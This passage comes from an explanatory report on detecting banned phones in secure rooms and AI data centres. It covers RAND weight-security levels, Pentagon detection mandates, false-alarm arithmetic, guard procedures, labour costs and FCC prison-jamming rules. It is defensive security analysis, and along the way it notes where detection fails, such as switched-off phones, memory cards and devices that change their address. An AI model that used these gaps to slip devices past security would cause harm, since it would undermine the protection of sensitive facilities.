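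RAND acknowledges some of this uncertainty, reporting that its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. One SL3 option lets engineers work freely with the weights in an isolated room, provided that no storage device enters or leaves. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to ensure that people carry no digital technology. This warning is well founded, because a memory card responds weakly to every instrument described so far.

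In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. A later RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models and concludes that owners could build them with proven technology. These facilities would have fixed software, one-way data links and restricted physical access, which would make them suitable for only a few uses. Fewer people and objects would enter, so devices would be easier to detect. This would probably help more than any improvement to the instruments.

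The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified environments. Bastille (2026) recommends wireless intrusion detection for AI data centres. This is sensible for detecting phones and rogue access points, but the company sells such systems.

New standards are on the way. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft for comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on SL5 requirements for AI data centres, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for a security standard. RAND had stressed in 2024 that its levels were not a standard, so an SL3 standard would be a significant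 step. For device detection, the most useful addition would be a test that specifies which devices to look for, at what distance from running racks, and how many a sweep has to find.

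## How well do these systems work in daily use?

A sensor that performs well in a laboratory may be a poor buy if guards stop responding to its alarms. Daily performance depends on how many people pass through the room, how often they bring a phone by mistake, and how much time the guards have. The US Department of Defense, the largest customer for such systems, planned to buy them before there was much public evidence on any of this.

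### The 2023 memo and its deadline

In a memo dated 30 June 2023, Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, told the services and agencies to "program for" electronic device detection by 30 September 2024 in the department's most restricted rooms, which hold intelligence material and secret programmes. The memo followed the arrest of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who had shared classified documents online.

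In Pentagon budgeting, to "program for" something means to put it into the multi-year spending plan. The money still has to get through the annual budget and Congress before an agency can sign a contract, install the sensors and test them. An agency could therefore meet the deadline without installing any new sensors.

Eight weeks after the deadline, the chief technology officer of Bastille wrote in Military Embedded Systems that these detection capabilities were largely new to the department and would need funding, design and installation over time. The article is reasonable evidence that coverage was far from complete in late 2024. Bastille sells such systems, so it benefits from saying that much work remains, but it would also benefit from advertising finished installations. Counting the rooms equipped since then would require contracts, acceptance tests or audits, because the deadline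 doesn't show how many were equipped.

Phone sensors would probably not have stopped Teixeira. Court papers describe him taking documents home and photographing them there. Other parts of the memo, such as stricter access controls and better audit trails, are more relevant to his case.

### Vendor trials and independent tests

Epiq Solutions' *Enhancing Cybersecurity Through Continuous Wireless Device Detection* describes a 48-hour trial at a military base shared by several services. Engineers put sensors in the ceiling within a few hours and drew a virtual boundary around a network operations centre and the entry area where staff swipe their badges. The system recorded a device with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth entering at 1 a.m., moving into the operations centre and leaving the same way. The security officer compared the times with the badge records and identified the person carrying it.

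This is a good demonstration of the system working, but it covers only one device. The company doesn't say how many devices entered during the 48 hours, so the detection probability can't be calculated. It also doesn't say how many alerts the system raised or how large its location errors were. The product is on a Pentagon list of approved network equipment, but the listing requires passing tests of interoperability and cybersecurity, which provide little evidence of how many phones a product finds.

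Independent figures exist for simpler instruments. In the 2016 prison assessment that CJTEC cites, handheld radio detectors gave no false alarms but missed every phone that wasn't placing a call.

A buyer can measure both detection and false alarms with a fairly small trial. To measure detection, staff carry test phones into the room at times the operators don't know. If the system finds all of 29 phones, the buyer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of phones like these, because a system that found fewer would get through 29 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time:

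$$0.9^{29} = 0.047.$$

The test phones should include idle ones and several models on different networks, since a phone in a video call is far too easy.

False alarms take longer to measure because they are rarer. With no false alarms in *n* entries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the same level of confidence. If 400 people had entered during the 48-hour trial without a false alarm, the true rate could still have been 0.75%, or 1.5 false alarms a day in a room with 200 daily entries. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 entries without a false alarm, or 15 working days in that room.

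### Can a decoded signal be a false alarm?

The Bastille article in Military Embedded Systems claims that systems which decode packets have "zero false alarms for device detection". Epiq Solutions makes a similar claim for its own product. Both companies mean that any valid packet a sensor decodes must have come from a wireless device. This is very nearly true, and is an advantage over energy detectors.

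A guard needs to know whether a banned device is in the room. A decoded packet shows that some device transmitted, but not whether the device was in the room or whether its owner was allowed to have it. A system that perfectly decodes a signal from a phone in the corridor still raises a false alarm if it places the phone in the room.

How often that happens depends on the location error. Suppose 500 phones a day pass along a corridor 2 m outside the wall, and the system estimates each phone's position once. The error across the wall follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, which is good by indoor standards. The owner can choose where to set the alarm boundary.

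| Boundary | False alarms from the corridor | Chance of an alarm for a phone 2 m inside the wall |
|---|---|---|
| At the wall | About 79 a day | 84% |
| 2 m inside the wall | About 11 a day | 50% |
| 4 m inside the wall | Fewer than 1 a day | 16% |

Moving the boundary inwards gets rid of the false alarms, but the system then misses most phones in a wide strip along the wall. Averaging several estimates is better. Four independent estimates halve the error, and with the boundary at the wall this gives about 11 false alarms a day and a 98% chance of an alarm for the phone inside. But errors caused by reflections tend to stay the same while a phone stays still, so they don't average out. Shielding, or sensors on both sides of the wall, would help more.

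The remaining false alarms come from permitted devices that are missing from the list. A visitor may bring an approved Bluetooth hearing aid or insulin pump, or a technician may replace a permitted printer without telling the security office. The sensor detects these devices correctly, but the guard still makes a wasted trip. An up-to-date list reduces such alarms, so part of a system's false alarm rate depends on the buyer's paperwork and can't appear in any vendor's specification.

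### Two hundred entries a day

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is low, because almost everybody who enters a secure room obeys the rules. Suppose a room has 200 entries a day and one entry in 1,000 involves a banned phone. The system detects 90% of those phones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other entries. These values are assumed for easy arithmetic.

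On an average day, 0.2 phones come in and the system detects 0.18 of them, or about one every five and a half days. The other 199.8 entries produce two false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 2.0} = 0.08.$$

Only about one alarm in twelve comes from a banned phone. Over 250 working days, the guards answer about 545 alarms and find 45 phones, while five more phones get past the system.

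The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% of entries | 0.18 | 0.2 | 47% |
| One entry in 10,000 involves a phone | 0.018 | 2.0 | 0.9% |
| One entry in 20 involves a phone | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |

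Lowering the false alarm rate makes an alarm much more likely to be real, but improving detection has little effect. Guards also face a higher proportion of false alarms when staff are more careful with their phones. If staff bring phones in a tenth as often, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even with the same equipment.

The last row is closer to a prison than to an office. *No Bars Behind Bars* (Gantert, 2026) reports that 20 state corrections departments recovered 25,840 phones in a 2020 study. Where phones are this common, most alarms from even a mediocre detector are likely to be real, so prison staff may come to trust a detector that guards at a quiet government office would soon ignore. A buyer should use the detection and false alarm rates from a prison evaluation to recalculate the share of real alarms for their own building.

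### A second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each check detects 90% of phones and gives a false alarm for 1% of other entries, and the guards act only when both agree. If the checks are independent, both will detect a real phone 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and both will give a false alarm for one in 10,000 other entries (0.01 × 0.01).

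| Rule for acting | Phones found in a year | Phones missed | False alarms in a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45 | 5 | 500 | 8% |
| Both checks, independent | 40 or 41 | 9 or 10 | 5 | 89% |
| Both checks, with half of each one's false alarms shared | 40 or 41 | 9 or 10 | About 250 | 14% |
| Either check, independent | 49 or 50 | Fewer than 1 | About 990 | 5% |

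If the two checks are independent and staff respond only when both raise an alarm, false alarms fall from 500 a year to about five, but the number of missed phones roughly doubles. An office where people occasionally forget a phone in a jacket can probably accept the extra misses. The owner of a room with a few visitors a week and very valuable secrets would do better to follow up every alarm from either check.

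The third row shows what two radio sensors of the same type may deliver. A phone in the corridor or an unlisted hearing aid can set off both, and then the second sensor adds very little. A guard with a handheld metal detector provides a much more independent check, because a phone in the corridor doesn't affect the detector. Asking people whether they are carrying a device may work even better. Epiq Solutions considers phones and watches that authorised staff carry in, often by accident, to be the most common problem, and someone who has forgotten a phone will usually find it when asked.

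### After the alarm

The guard who receives an alarm first checks the position, the time and the list of permitted devices, which may settle the matter without a visit. If it doesn't, speed matters because the signal may not last. A phone that has just sent one of its periodic cellular messages may not send another for 54 minutes. Someone who arrives with a handheld receiver two minutes after the alarm may hear nothing, which is weak evidence that the alarm was false.

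Most alarms can be handled routinely. The guard asks the people near the indicated position to check their pockets and bags, takes charge of any phone, and records who had it and how long it was in the room. The security officer then decides whether the phone could have picked up anything sensitive. It's best to leave the phone's contents alone until a specialist can examine it, since an untrained person looking through it may change the records that would show whether it was recording.

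If nobody admits to a phone and the signal comes back, the owner has to consider that someone has planted a device. The people in the room should move their discussion elsewhere without saying why, because an eavesdropper who hears of a search may switch the device off, as Soviet operators did in Moscow. If the sensor's history shows the signal only on weekday mornings, a sweep team should come then.

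Badge records can help identify a carrier who has already left. This was easy in Epiq's trial because few people walk into an operations centre at 1 a.m. It is harder if the device comes in during the morning rush, when four people swipe their badges within the margin of error of the recorded time, and later leaves with another group of four. If the other three people in each group are a random selection from the remaining 199, the chance that the two groups share anyone besides the carrier is about 4.5% (3 × 3 ÷ 199), so two crossings are usually enough. The chance is higher if colleagues arrive and leave together, and the comparison fails if the phone changes its address inside and the system can no longer track it. Badge records also omit anyone who followed a colleague through the door without swiping.

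### Putting the methods together

Permanent sensors, sweeps and physical searches work on different schedules and miss different devices, which is the main reason to combine them. In addition to regular sweeps, an owner should order a sweep after building work or an unexplained alarm.

Combining the published detection rates of two methods as if the methods were independent will usually overstate how many phones they detect together. Suppose 50 phones a year reach the door, and a search there finds 80% of them. Sensors that find 90% of phones would detect nine of the remaining ten if those were typical phones, but they are unlikely to be. If the search mostly catches phones that people forgot about, the ten may include several that someone deliberately switched off, and the sensors find few of those.

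A good search at the door also makes each sensor alarm less likely to be real. With only ten phones a year getting through, the sensors in the example produce nine real alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% are real. The guards may conclude that the sensors are useless, even though each real alarm is now more serious because the phone has already got past a search. The owner should either reduce the sensors' false alarm rate or set up a quick second check before tightening the search at the door.

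Unannounced tests help keep the guards alert. If a supervisor carries a test phone into the room once a week, the guards have about 50 extra real alarms a year to find, and the owner can regularly measure how well the sensor and guards together detect phones. If a sensor detects 90% of phones but guards follow up only half of the alarms, they find only 45% of the phones.

### What it costs

Reliable prices are hard to find, and one building's price is a poor guide to another's. The price of a sensor system depends on how many receivers it needs to cover the cellular bands in parallel, how many rooms it protects and whether the owner needs location as well as detection. WVTF's *FCC votes to allow contraband cell phone jamming at state prisons* (2026) reports an Urban Institute estimate of $1.5–2.5 million per facility for phone-blocking technology in prisons. A prison system has to cover cell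 blocks and yards and block phones as well as find them, so the estimate is of very little use for predicting what sensors for one boardroom would cost.

Labour is easier to estimate. The table uses the room with 200 entries a day and 250 working days a year. The time for each task is an assumption.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Searching everyone at the door | 1 minute per entry | About 830 |
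| Answering false alarms | 500 alarms, 15 minutes each | 125 |
| Quarterly sweeps | 2 specialists for 8 hours | 64 |
| Monthly sweeps | 2 specialists for 8 hours | 192 |

The search at the door takes by far the most time, even without counting the time people spend in line. False alarms take more hours than quarterly sweeps. Guards spend about 2.8 hours on false alarms for each phone found, which seems tolerable. If the false alarm rate were 5% instead of 1%, answering false alarms would take over 600 hours a year, and many owners would probably turn the sensitivity down or the system off. The specialists who do the sweeps cost considerably more per hour than guards, so the table understates the cost of the sweeps.

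These figures suggest spending money on lowering the false alarm rate, for example through better location or shielding for one troublesome wall, before buying a slightly more sensitive sensor. An owner can test this cheaply by logging every alarm and its cause for a month.

### Why private owners don't jam phones

In the United States, the main reason to detect phones rather than jam them is legal. A jammer transmits signals on the frequencies that phones use, so that they can't communicate. Gomez (2025), a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, points out in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the Communications Act of 1934 forbids anyone to interfere with authorised radio signals. The law also bars selling or importing jammers for private use. A company that installed one in its boardroom would be breaking the law even if the signal never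 left the building's land, because it would still block visitors' lawful calls.

On 19 November 2026 the FCC opened an exception for state and local prisons and jails. Neenan (2026) explains in *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* that the order creates a new category of unauthorised signals, which includes those of contraband phones. Signals in this category lose the protection that the 1934 Act gives authorised signals. News reports call the vote unanimous, but according to Gantert, Gomez dissented from part of the order because it didn't clearly stop prisons from passing the cost on to inmates' families.

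The exception is narrow. Jamming is optional, and a prison that wants to do it must apply to the FCC and describe its plans, according to UA.News' *US regulator allows prisons to jam contraband phones*. It must also show through tests that the signal stays inside the approved area, and tell the neighbours before switching the equipment on. Gantert adds that the rules include a way to stop the jamming quickly if lawful users complain of interference. Federal prisons could already use the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones* (2026), which also quotes FCC chairman Brendan Carr: "We aren't considering jamming outside this unique context." On these accounts, the order does not allow private owners to jam signals in boardrooms or data centres.

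Prison tests of jammers show why regulators are cautious. According to the Los Angeles Times, a briefcase-sized jammer cut off phones around an auditorium in a South Carolina prison in 2008 while service outside continued. But TIA (2025), a telecommunications trade association, cites a federal test in the same state that found a risk of harmful interference at both 20 and 40 m from the jammer. The testers did not try to find out how far the risk extended.

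CTIA, the mobile operators' lobby, says low-power jammers in a more recent South Carolina pilot blocked emergency calls and affected network equipment up to 4 km away, UA.News reports. It also says half to two-thirds of calls from the targeted phones still went through in open recreation areas. CTIA opposes jamming, so these results need independent confirmation, but the distance is physically plausible. On the shared 5G bands near 3.5 GHz, a jammer aimed at phones also reaches the tower's receiver. Free-space loss over 4 km is about 115 dB, so a 100 mW jamming signal in a 5 MHz channel would arrive at −95 dBm. That is 3 dB above the receiver's noise floor in the CEPT example, before counting the gain of the tower's antenna. Walls would weaken the signal, so the effect would be strongest where there is a clear line of sight between the jammer and the tower.

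Critics also argue that the price of jamming leaves out the harm to law-abiding people nearby who lose service. ITIF, a technology think tank, makes this argument in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026). It prefers managed access, in which a small cellular network inside the prison takes over the phones within range and connects only approved ones. A private owner can't simply install one of these networks either, because it transmits on frequencies licensed to the mobile operators and needs their agreement.

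Even a legal jammer would be a poor choice for most secure rooms. WVTF cites the Urban Institute's warning that a jammed phone can still take pictures and record sound, and that someone can carry the files out on the phone or a memory card. Stopping calls may be enough in a prison, but recording is often the main threat in a secure room.

A jammer would also interfere with the room's own sensors. It fills the bands they monitor with noise, so an energy detector would either sound constantly or need a much higher threshold, and a decoder would lose weak packets. A jammed phone also stops transmitting on the cellular bands, which makes it harder to find while it keeps recording. Shielding has the same drawback, but it is generally legal, emits nothing and prevents phones in the corridor from setting off alarms.
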